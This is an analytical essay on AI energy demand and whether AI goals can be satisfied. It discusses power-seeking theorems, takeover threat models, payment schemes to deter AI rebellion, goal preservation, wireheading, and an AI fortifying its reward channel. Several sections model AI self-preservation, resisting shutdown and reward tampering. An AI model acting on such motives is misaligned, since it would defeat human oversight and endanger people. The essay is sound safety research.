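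None of these studies measured demand for AI, and an elasticity estimated from modest price changes may not hold for a tenfold change. The size of the price fall is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. An Epoch AI newsletter calls this the fastest price fall for any transformative technology in history (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

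Evidence from AI itself is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models. Demand was inelastic overall, because many buyers paid more for a better model. But there was a Jevons effect for some very cheap, fast models, which developers built into so many products that total token use rose sharply. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the most price-sensitive part of the market. If their demand is inelastic, demand from large companies with long contracts probably is too.

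New abilities are the most likely missing cause. Someone who pays for an agent that can repair software is buying a service that hardly existed two years earlier. Electric light similarly offered Victorian households more than cheap gas did. Cheaper tokens made agents affordable, but few people would buy them if the repairs didn't work. Investment also matters, because companies that have ordered chips and secured power will try to keep the chips in use, cutting prices or adding AI to existing products if necessary.

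Backfire is much more likely to come from better software than from more energy-efficient chips. A reader of Masley's post points out that power is only about 10 per cent of the cost of AI computing, so a chip that costs the same but halves the electricity per operation lowers the total cost by about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, people would use about 5 per cent more computing, and electricity use would fall by about 47 per cent. An algorithm that halves the number of operations per task halves the whole cost, so people would use it for twice as many tasks and electricity use wouldn't fall.

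While electricity is the bottleneck, both gains have the same effect. A company with a fixed grid connection and customers waiting will use all the power that connection allows, however efficient its machines are, so the rebound is 100 per cent whatever the elasticity.

Doing 2025's AI tasks at 2024's efficiency would have taken about 1,550 TWh, three times what all data centres used. Nobody could have supplied that much electricity, so the number of tasks couldn't have grown as it did without the efficiency gains. But without those gains, companies might have filled the same data centres with fewer, more expensive tasks. The evidence supports a large rebound but doesn't establish that efficiency raised total electricity use.

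### Savings and growth elsewhere in the economy

AI also changes how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy final users consume worldwide. But AI may also speed up economic growth, which the agency thinks would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent that year. Demand would rise less than output, because most of the extra growth would be in office-based services in rich countries.

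The table gives a rough balance of the two. If 13 EJ is 3 per cent, the total is about 433 EJ, and 1 to 4 per cent of that is 4.3 to 17.3 EJ. For data centres, the table uses their projected energy use in 2030, 3.4 EJ, which includes uses other than AI but leaves out growth after 2030.

| EJ per year around 2035 | Small growth effect | Large growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand from faster growth | +4.3 | +17.3 |
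| Data centres | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Savings, if companies achieve all of them | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Balance | −5.3 | +7.7 |
| Balance if rebound cancels 55% of the savings | +1.9 | +14.9 |

The last row uses the median rebound from Brockway and colleagues' review of economic models. That row probably overstates the problem, because part of the rebound is faster growth, which the first row already includes. Even so, AI could plausibly lower or raise the world's energy use by a few per cent, and its data centres' electricity use isn't the largest part of the calculation.

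Masley is optimistic and compares AI with solar panels. Making a panel takes energy, but the panel saves much more, so it is good news when panel factories use more energy. Something similar could be true of AI. Google says that five of its products, including Maps, prevented about 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, when all the world's data centres emitted about 180 million.

The comparison works only if AI saves more than it uses, as solar panels demonstrably do. Luccioni and colleagues call the claimed benefits largely hypothetical and note that oil companies use AI too. They cite an estimate that one deal between Microsoft and ExxonMobil could raise oil and gas output by the equivalent of 50,000 barrels a day. Masley accepts that self-driving cars might make travel so cheap and easy that people drive much more. Another of Masley's readers objects that the savings and the growth come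 from different kinds of AI. A small program that controls a building's heating can save energy without a new data centre, while the new centres mostly serve chatbots, video generators and agents.

The 13 EJ also depends on companies and governments adopting the technology. In the IEA's survey of energy companies, the biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The agency expects energy policy and energy technology to affect demand in 2035 much more than any growth AI brings.

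## Goals that can be satisfied and goals that cannot

Companies and their customers decide how much energy AI uses today, but an AI system that could choose for itself how much energy, land or computing to acquire might choose a very different amount. Smith expects a more capable system to choose to acquire less. A simple model shows that whether this is right depends on the system's goal.

### How ability changes demand

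Suppose an agent can acquire resources *r* at a cost of *c* per unit, and its ability *a* multiplies the effect of whatever it uses. An agent with *a* = 2 gets as much done with one unit as an agent with *a* = 1 gets done with two. The agent picks the *r* that gives the largest value of

*V*(*ar*) − *cr*

where *V* is how much it values the result. It stops when another unit would add no more value than it costs. The model is only an illustration, and its formulas don't describe any real system.

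A satiable goal can take the form *V* = 1 − exp(−*ar*), where *V* is the value of using *r* units of a resource and *a* sets how quickly that value approaches its limit of 1. Each extra unit adds less than the one before. The marginal value, *a* exp(−*ar*), equals the cost per unit, *c*, when *r* = ln(*a*/*c*)/*a*, and using more than this is not worthwhile. The table compares this goal with two whose value has no upper limit, using *c* = 0.01.

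| Value of the result | Best amount of resources | When *a* = 1 | When *a* = 2 | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−*ar*) | ln(*a*/*c*)/*a* | 4.6 | 2.6 | 15% |
| ln(*ar*) | 1/*c* | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| √(*ar*) | *a*/(4*c*²) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 300% |

The last column treats ability as a kind of efficiency, so doubling it should halve the resources an agent needs. The agent with the satiable goal keeps most of that saving. The agent with the square-root goal shows a large backfire, meaning it uses more resources than before, because greater ability makes each unit of resources more valuable to it.

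Smith's prediction therefore holds for the satiable goal, except at very low ability. An agent with ability *a* below 0.01 takes nothing, because it would give up more for resources than it would gain from them. As ability grows beyond that, demand rises to a peak of about 37 units at *a* = 0.027, then falls. This is the shape of the environmental Kuznets curve, with ability in place of income.

The cost *c* can be money, effort, the risk of getting caught, or damage to something else the agent cares about. In the next table, ability stays at 1 and the cost falls.

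| Value of the result | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = one millionth | *c* = one trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−*r*) | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| ln(*r*) | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| √*r* | 2,500 | 250 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ |

As the cost approaches zero, all three agents take without limit. Even the agent with the satiable goal always gains something from another unit, so it would take everything if resources were free. But its demand grows extremely slowly, and at a cost of 10⁻⁵⁰ per unit it would still want only 115 units. Smith's bliss point is a stronger condition, because an agent at that point would gain nothing from more.

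A more capable AI would probably also find resources easier to get. If the effort needed per unit halves whenever ability doubles, the first doubling still lowers the satiable agent's demand, from 4.6 to 3.0, but raises the square-root agent's from 2,500 to 20,000. If the doubling instead cut the effort per unit from 0.01 to 0.000001, the satiable agent's demand would rise from 4.6 to 7.3. Greater ability can therefore increase demand even when the goal is satiable, if it makes resources easy enough to get.

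### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The model assumes that resources help the agent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that they would help nearly any capable system with goals. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists the tendencies he expected in such systems: improving themselves, protecting their goals from change, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and behaving like rational economic agents.

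The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means, in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For example, an AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi could always use more computers, and it would have a reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state the thesis precisely. He imagines a rational agent whose goals we know nothing about, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent chooses between two situations, each of which lets it bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. If one situation offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If one situation lets the agent bring about any outcome it might want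 with even a slightly higher probability, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing often have this effect, though he calls the connection tenuous because it assumes that they help with every possible aim. He also points out that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so they often can't be ranked by power. He thinks the thesis predicts behaviour better for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

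The thesis is compatible with satiation, because it doesn't cover how much an agent would give up for more resources. Both agents in the model prefer more, but they differ in how much they would risk to get it. Suppose each has ability 1 and can double its resources at some risk of losing everything. The square-root agent accepts a risk of up to 29 per cent, however much it already has. The satiable agent accepts up to about 1 per cent when it has 4.6 units, and only about 0.01 per cent when it has 9.2.

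### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The philosopher David Thorstad is the most detailed critic of the step from "resources are useful" to "AI will take over". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
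- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The satiable agent in the worked model also limits its pursuit of resources. With ability 1 and a cost of 0.01, it benefits from resources and pursues them, so the first two claims hold, but it stops at 4.6 units.

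Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can enter a room with many options, enter a room with fewer, or shut down for good. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to these places. At least as many assignments favour the larger room over the smaller one as the reverse, and at least as many favour the smaller room over shutdown as the reverse. They conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

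Thorstad replies that the theorem concerns keeping options open, and that the conjecture about resources goes beyond it. He also considers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now enter Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, engineers have an easy fix. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that those states are much alike, then counting states doesn't predict what agents do.

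His other main objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, it strips that region whenever this brings a net gain elsewhere. If it does care, it still takes resources from the region when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this is a familiar trade-off problem with familiar solutions, such as limiting how much utility the agent can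 gain. If the agent could gain at most 0.01 units of utility elsewhere and would lose 0.02 by ruining the human region, it won't ruin that region.

I think these criticisms of the theorems succeed, but they don't show that real AI systems will have safe goals. Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people consider wrong, but a system that can do this might still do wrong when that would serve its goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about this difference between identifying what is wrong and avoiding it.

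### One insatiable part, doubt and defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI's satiable goals would not keep us safe. People's desire for oxygen can be satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen at home. The same person may also want to make the world better, however much it has already improved, and that one insatiable preference is enough to keep them from ever being fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably have many strange preferences and that at least one would be hard to satisfy.

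The logic is correct, but the size of the effect depends on costs. Suppose an agent gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to the satiable goal and 0.1 per cent to the logarithmic one. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, the agent takes about 4.6 units, and the logarithmic goal makes almost no difference. At a cost of one millionth per unit, it takes about 1,000 units, compared with 13.8 if it had only the satiable goal.

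A small preference whose value rises in direct proportion to resources is more dangerous. If the preference has a weight of 0.001, an agent with ability 1 ignores it when a unit of resources costs more than 0.001 and takes everything when a unit costs less. An agent with ten times the ability takes everything at any cost below 0.01. An AI could therefore look satisfied while resources were expensive, then abruptly start taking everything as it became more capable.

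Yudkowsky and Soares add that a goal can be insatiable because the agent is never certain it has succeeded. An AI that only wanted to paint one car red could keep spending energy on making sure the car was red.

How much this matters depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the doubt. Suppose the AI starts with a 10 per cent doubt and each check halves it. After 30 checks the doubt is about one in ten billion. Another check is then worth less than a ten-billionth of the whole task, so almost any other consideration would stop the AI. If the doubt instead shrinks in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is the amount of resources used, the best amount is 1/√*c*, where *c* is the share of the task's value lost per unit used. That is 1,000 units if *c* is one millionth and 1 million if *c* is one trillionth. Doubt therefore leads to extreme behaviour mainly in an agent that cares about almost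 nothing except the task or loses almost nothing by using more resources.

Their third reason is defence. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might gather matter and build defences in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later. I find this the most convincing of the three, because the amount of defence an agent needs depends on how strong its enemies are, not on how modest its goal is. Two agents that each wanted very little could still end up in an arms race. But defence also uses resources, and a quarrel with a neighbour over them could be a bigger risk than an alien fleet that may not exist.

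### Would a tiny preference protect us?

If small preferences can make an AI take more, they can also make it leave something alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this point in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. For humanity today, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on many causes, including the environment. Even a very slight wish for humans to survive, or to die, would therefore outweigh the resources at stake.

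Suppose an AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, and values humanity's survival one billionth as much as everything it could ever own. Sparing people requires giving up a trillionth of those resources, so the AI spares them, because it values their survival a thousand times as much as what it gives up. The difference is even larger for an AI that has a goal that can be satisfied and already has plenty, because the resources it gives up are worth almost nothing to it.

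Christiano's figure of one trillionth measures Earth against everything an AI might eventually own. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI would start on Earth, and that taking the planet apart may be the most straightforward way to begin. Leaving it intact could slow the AI down. But if that only delayed a ten-billion-year project by one year, the loss would be one ten-billionth of the total, which is a hundred times Christiano's figure but still tiny.

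The harder question is whether an AI would have a small preference for keeping people around. Soares observes that horses lost most of their economic use but are still around because some people like having them. For people to survive in the same way, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than anything else it could make from the same atoms, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to train an AI to have that preference.

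*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. Its preferences could slightly resemble ours and still lead to a terrible future. People care about chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered anyway because people also want land and timber.

Chimpanzees are a less discouraging example than they seem, because the people who clear their forests often need the income, and protecting a forest costs much more than a trillionth of what those people have. Even so, Christiano's argument works only if an AI cares about people in roughly the way they would want. If protecting people takes few resources, the AI doesn't have to care as much, but that doesn't make it care in that way.

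### Agents that settle for enough

One could also try to build an agent that chooses a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon named this "satisficing" in the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of an AI that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets that target once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, because 90 per cent of ten is nine. A maximiser would keep making paperclips for as long as it could.

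A satisficer that wants at least nine paperclips could buy ten from a shop, or it could seize a factory and make millions. Both plans meet the target, so it has no reason to prefer buying them, and its safety depends on which plan it happens to consider first. It could also build a maximiser, which would be a very reliable way to get at least nine paperclips. It might even turn itself into one.

A designer could instead tell the AI to maximise the probability of having at least nine paperclips. It would then have no use for a millionth paperclip, but it could always raise the probability slightly by counting again or by guarding the ones it had. Unless the AI is also penalised for using resources, this goal may favour extreme plans, which the satisficing rule only allows.

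A quantilizer is an attempt to avoid both problems. It starts from a large collection of ordinary plans, such as those people would devise, ranks them by how well they would work, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance that the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan is at most 1 in 10,000. This protection weakens if the AI makes millions of choices, or if people would never think of a plan good enough for the task. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem.

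### Making a capable system lazy

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lazy AI may not be safe, even though lazy people seldom become tyrants. Laziness limits effort, but how much that effort achieves depends on ability. Many people who say they have no great ambitions might well accept if a trustworthy genie offered to wipe out malaria. A sufficiently capable AI could change the world as easily as they could make that wish.

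A lazy AI may also build a harder-working AI to do its job if that takes less effort than doing the job itself, and the new AI may not be lazy. The website's shorter page *Can we just make it lazy?* puts this as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

Designers could try to stop a lazy AI from handing its work to a powerful servant by making it count everything its servants do as its own effort. They would then need a definition of "servant" that covered companies it hired, programs it started and people it persuaded. The AI might also hesitate because a powerful servant with slightly different goals could act against it. The argument shows that laziness alone is unreliable as a safeguard, but a lazy AI wouldn't necessarily consider a powerful servant the easiest solution.

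Training is another difficulty. Developers could penalise a system for doing more than a task requires, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be a "surface patch" that would disappear once developers pushed the system to do something as hard as curing cancer. They believe "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and they offer no experiment to support it. Their commercial argument is easier to check. Customers pay for agents that keep trying after the tenth failure, so a company that made its agents give up early would lose business.

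### Giving an AI what it wants

Developers may not need to change an AI's preferences if they can satisfy them with few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes satisfying preferences that training created by accident. Its main example is an AI that wants high scores from the process that grades its work. A company can give it a high score using almost no resources.

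The post compares such preferences to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, and almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving. But someone with enough to eat can get hungry every day and still be a good person. The danger comes from putting the AI in a situation where it has to cheat to get what it wants.

Under the proposed method, developers offer the AI real choices to find an easily provided reward that it likes as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best such reward. They then give it that reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. If the AI has no other unintended preferences, it has a reason to rebel only when its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the reward. With 90 per cent confidence, that threshold is about 89 per cent. A satisfied AI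 might also do more honest safety research, since it would gain little by fooling its graders.

The author concedes several limits:

- The AI may also have ambitious goals that no cheap payment can satisfy. If 90 per cent of its motivation is cheap to satisfy and 10 per cent is a wish for power, satisfying the first part leaves the wish for power in charge, although the AI would still be afraid of losing its payments.
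- It may not believe that the developers will pay, especially since they control almost everything it sees.
- It may overestimate its chances of taking over, or be so powerful that it is right to be confident. The author doesn't expect the method to work on AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity.
- It may become lazy. More training could fix that, but might also make it want more, so that the old payment no longer satisfies it.

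Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. In two short, informal conversations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences of its own. That may have been true, or it may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad, and the conversations can't show which.

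Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and recommends training AI systems to have something close to a satiable goal. Its formula for the value of wealth *w* is 1 − exp(−α*w*), the same shape as the satiable goal in the worked model. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability *p*, that failure would leave it with nothing, and that its developers would keep a promise to pay it with probability *q*. The smallest payment that stops it from rebelling is then

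*x* = −ln(1 − *p*/*q*)/α

With α = 0.01 per dollar, *p* = 50 per cent and *q* = 51 per cent, the payment is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. If *q* is 90 per cent, $81 is enough. An AI that valued each unit of resources equally would demand more than half the universe.

The formula also shows that this approach fails when *p* is greater than *q*. No payment is then large enough, because even a huge promised sum is worth at most *q* to the AI. A larger α doesn't solve this problem and creates another, because a very cautious AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might never come.

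Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that learned caution with small sums mostly kept it when the stakes were astronomical. Those stakes were presumably hypothetical, since nobody can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. Forethought also disputes that such an AI would be lazy. The formula describes which gambles the AI accepts, not how hard it works for an extra dollar.

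The idea is older than either proposal. Anna Salamon, in the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, recommended research on "resource-satiable" designs, based mostly on work by Carl Shulman. She considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of getting all of it.

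A limit on what an AI wants gives no protection if the limit is high enough. If it is far more than the known universe could hold, the AI may bet everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics offers vastly more. Suppose the chance is 10⁻²⁰ and the possible gain is 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected gain is 10¹⁸⁰ copies, more than it could achieve by ordinary means. Salamon thinks even this AI might be fairly cautious about fighting over territory, since owning twice as much of the universe wouldn't make it twice as good at physics experiments.

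### Satisfied but still dangerous

An AI can be satisfied with an amount of resources that is small compared with what the universe contains but still disastrous for us. For example, an AI might be content with 10¹⁶ watts, which is only one part in 40 billion of the Sun's output but 500 times what humanity uses now. If it produced that much power on Earth from nuclear fuel, the waste heat would equal about 8 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, close to the 9 per cent that causes 6 °C of warming in Balbi and Lingam's model.

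An AI whose goals can be satisfied may also harm people while pursuing those goals, or to keep them satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans could build a rival superintelligence, and that this rival would threaten even an AI whose goals were already satisfied. The AI could deal with that threat by monitoring chip factories instead of killing anyone, but only if it had some reason to choose the gentler method.

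Caution can also be dangerous. Forethought describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is very averse to risk. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even a tiny chance of a future worse than extinction, even though it would have a bounded utility function and no particular desire for resources.

Conversely, an agent that is never satisfied can be harmless. Many people always want more money but never steal. An AI could want to calculate digits of pi forever and still use only the computers its owners gave it, if it put enough weight on not taking anyone else's. In the worked model, that weight is part of the cost *c*, and a high enough *c* keeps even the square-root agent's demand small.

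## Whether an AI that could change its goals would want less

The agents in those examples keep the goals they start with, whereas Smith's argument is about an AI that can change its goals and give itself a bliss point.

Local nonsatiation means that for every bundle of goods *x* and every distance ε > 0, some bundle within ε of *x* is strictly better than *x*. This fails at a bliss point, a bundle at least as good as every other. For example, an AI whose utility from *x* units of energy was −(*x* − 5)² would get the most utility from 5 units and would turn down a sixth even if it were free.

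This is correct for an AI that already has such a utility function. Smith's conclusion also requires the AI to choose that function over the one it has now, and to need few resources to stay at its bliss point. In the Marginal Revolution excerpt, he says an AI that can reach bliss won't want the universe "because you don't need to want that", but an AI may want something even if it doesn't need to want it.

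His proposal to let fairly smart AI edit its own utility function depends on the same choice. Presumably developers would allow this before the AI could take much by force.

### Judging a new goal by the present one

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to make a billion. It could edit its goal so that a hundred paperclips would satisfy it. It predicts that after the edit it would make a hundred paperclips and stop. It judges that future by its current goal, which values paperclips and not contentment. The edit would result in 999,999,900 fewer paperclips, so it refuses. A parent might similarly refuse a pill that would make them blissfully happy and indifferent to their children.

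Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that AI systems in general have a strong reason to prevent changes to their goals. He imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it used to want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often change its subgoals when it learns something new.

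*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* shows exactly what Smith's argument needs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines three types of agent by how they evaluate a change to themselves:

| Type of agent | Does it foresee that the edit will change its behaviour? | Which goal does it use to judge the result? | What it does with the paperclip edit |
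|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Yes | The present one | Refuses |
| Ignorant | No | The present one | Sees no difference, so might accept by accident |
| Hedonistic | Yes | The new one | Accepts |

Smith's prediction is right for the hedonistic agent, which judges plans by the goals it would have later. It could choose a utility function that gives every outcome, including being switched off, the highest possible score. It would then have no reason to take anything or to defend itself. But someone would first have to build such an agent, and after changing its goals, it would have no reason to work for its developers either.

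Greater intelligence doesn't turn a realistic agent into a hedonistic one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defines a machine's intelligence as its ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. That ability gives no reason to expect a machine to decide it has made enough paperclips and switch to a different goal.

A recent philosophical paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, disputes the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what its goals require. This may well show that changing goals isn't irrational, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to change them. An AI that can rationally abandon its goal could adopt one that needs more resources as easily as one that needs fewer.

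### Reasons to change a goal

An agent can sometimes achieve its present goals better by changing them. Omohundro mentions an agent that could deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting others see it. Another might save storage space by deleting a part of a very large utility function that it expected never to use. Bostrom adds that an agent might want to become compassionate, or might change its goals because others care what they are. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AI might edit its goals to cooperate or bargain better.

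Bargaining could lead an AI to want less. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a defeated military system would accept changes that kept some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 10 per cent chance of defeating humanity and making a billion paperclips, and gets nothing if it loses. Rebelling would yield 100 million paperclips on average. People offer to let it make 200 million if it edits its goal to want no more than that. It accepts, because the offer is worth twice as much as rebelling.

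If the AI's chance of winning a rebellion rises to 30 per cent, rebelling is worth an expected 300 million paperclips, and the AI refuses to limit its desires. In this example a more capable AI is less willing to limit its desires, the opposite of what Smith predicts. People would also have to check that the AI had really edited its goals, and it could use the same ability to add a desire for revenge.

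An agent with conflicting goals has another reason to edit them. A smoker who wants to quit would take a pill that removed the craving. An AI might similarly have a strong drive to finish its tasks and a weaker reluctance to take what belongs to others. It could end the conflict by removing either one, but it would want less only if it removed or weakened the drive.

Omohundro expects capable systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences because these waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle, using up time and fuel for no gain. Removing the inconsistency would not necessarily make an AI want less, because an AI with consistent preferences can still want everything.

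### Wireheading and the delusion box

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts that the rats neglected eating in order to activate the wire. Researchers now say an AI is "wireheading" when it takes control of its own reward signal, the number that measures how well it is doing, instead of earning a high reward in the intended way.

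Whether an AI has any reason to do this depends on its goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can stop playing and increase the counter directly, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the first case in a simple simulated grid. One tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. This is far more than the agent can earn elsewhere on the grid, so an agent that maximises reward does best by going to that tile.

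Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied the problem in theory. They gave idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that can change anything an agent observes before the agent receives it. Three of their four agents use it:

- The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by what it observes, so it makes the box show it the goal already achieved, if this is quicker than achieving it.
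- The prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility by predicting its observations correctly, makes the box produce something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently, because it can't learn about the world from signals it has programmed itself.

For the reward-seeking agent, they also calculate how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world with no box. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

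*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 uses the box once it is 67 per cent sure, while one that already earns 0.9 might wait until it is 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau support several of their results with arguments rather than full proofs, but this result is simple enough to check by hand.

The reward-seeking agent reaches a bliss point without changing its goal, because it still wants reward and now gets the maximum. It is probably the best real candidate for Smith's "harmless stoner", since it would choose contentment based on the goal it already has.

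Experts disagree about whether very capable systems would wirehead. In a 2013 survey of the research, Yampolskiy noted that many people expected such systems to choose not to, but he concluded that the problem was unsolved. One difficulty is that an AI learns about the world only through its sensors. Developers may mean to give it a goal about chess games but instead give it a goal about its sensor readings.

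Human addiction is a poor model for harmless contentment. People usually become addicted by satisfying a desire they already have, which changes what they want later, rather than by deciding in advance to want a drug more than anything else. Some then spend everything they own on the drug, or steal to pay for it. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, doesn't lose its ability to reason or to receive information about the world. It would therefore be much better at protecting its supply of reward.

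### Protecting the reward

The agents in that version of the delusion box can't die, but Ring and Orseau then let the environment change or delete an agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent's best strategy becomes the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to avoid losing the ability to do so. The goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to find a safe place to use the box.

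Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an AI could use all the energy on Earth to protect its reward. They summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI can't tell from past experience whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

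The reward then matches the paper, so the AI tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people could interfere, and using more energy could always reduce that risk a little further. The AI would therefore want to use all available energy to build a fortress around the camera, leaving none for growing food.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives six assumptions behind this conclusion. The AI forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and plans rationally when it is unsure which theory is right. It isn't strongly biased towards the source its designers intended. It can test the theories without giving up much, it has some way of taking over, and it would beat people who tried to stop it.

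The argument also depends on how much the AI cares about the distant future. Suppose it receives one unit of reward a year, has a probability *h* each year of losing the reward permanently, and discounts future rewards at a yearly rate *d*. Its expected total reward is roughly 1/(*d* + *h*). The table shows what it gains by reducing *h* from one in a million to one in ten million. The last column gives the largest risk of immediate, total loss it would accept for this reduction.

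| Discount rate | Gain, measured in time at full reward | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 million years | 90% |
| 1% a year | 3.3 days | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 10% a year | 47 minutes | About 1 in 110,000 |

An AI that doesn't discount the future would risk almost everything for stronger defences, while one with even a modest discount rate would make little effort to improve them. Cohen agrees that we shouldn't expect an AI to take such risks if it discounts heavily or cares only about its next few rewards.

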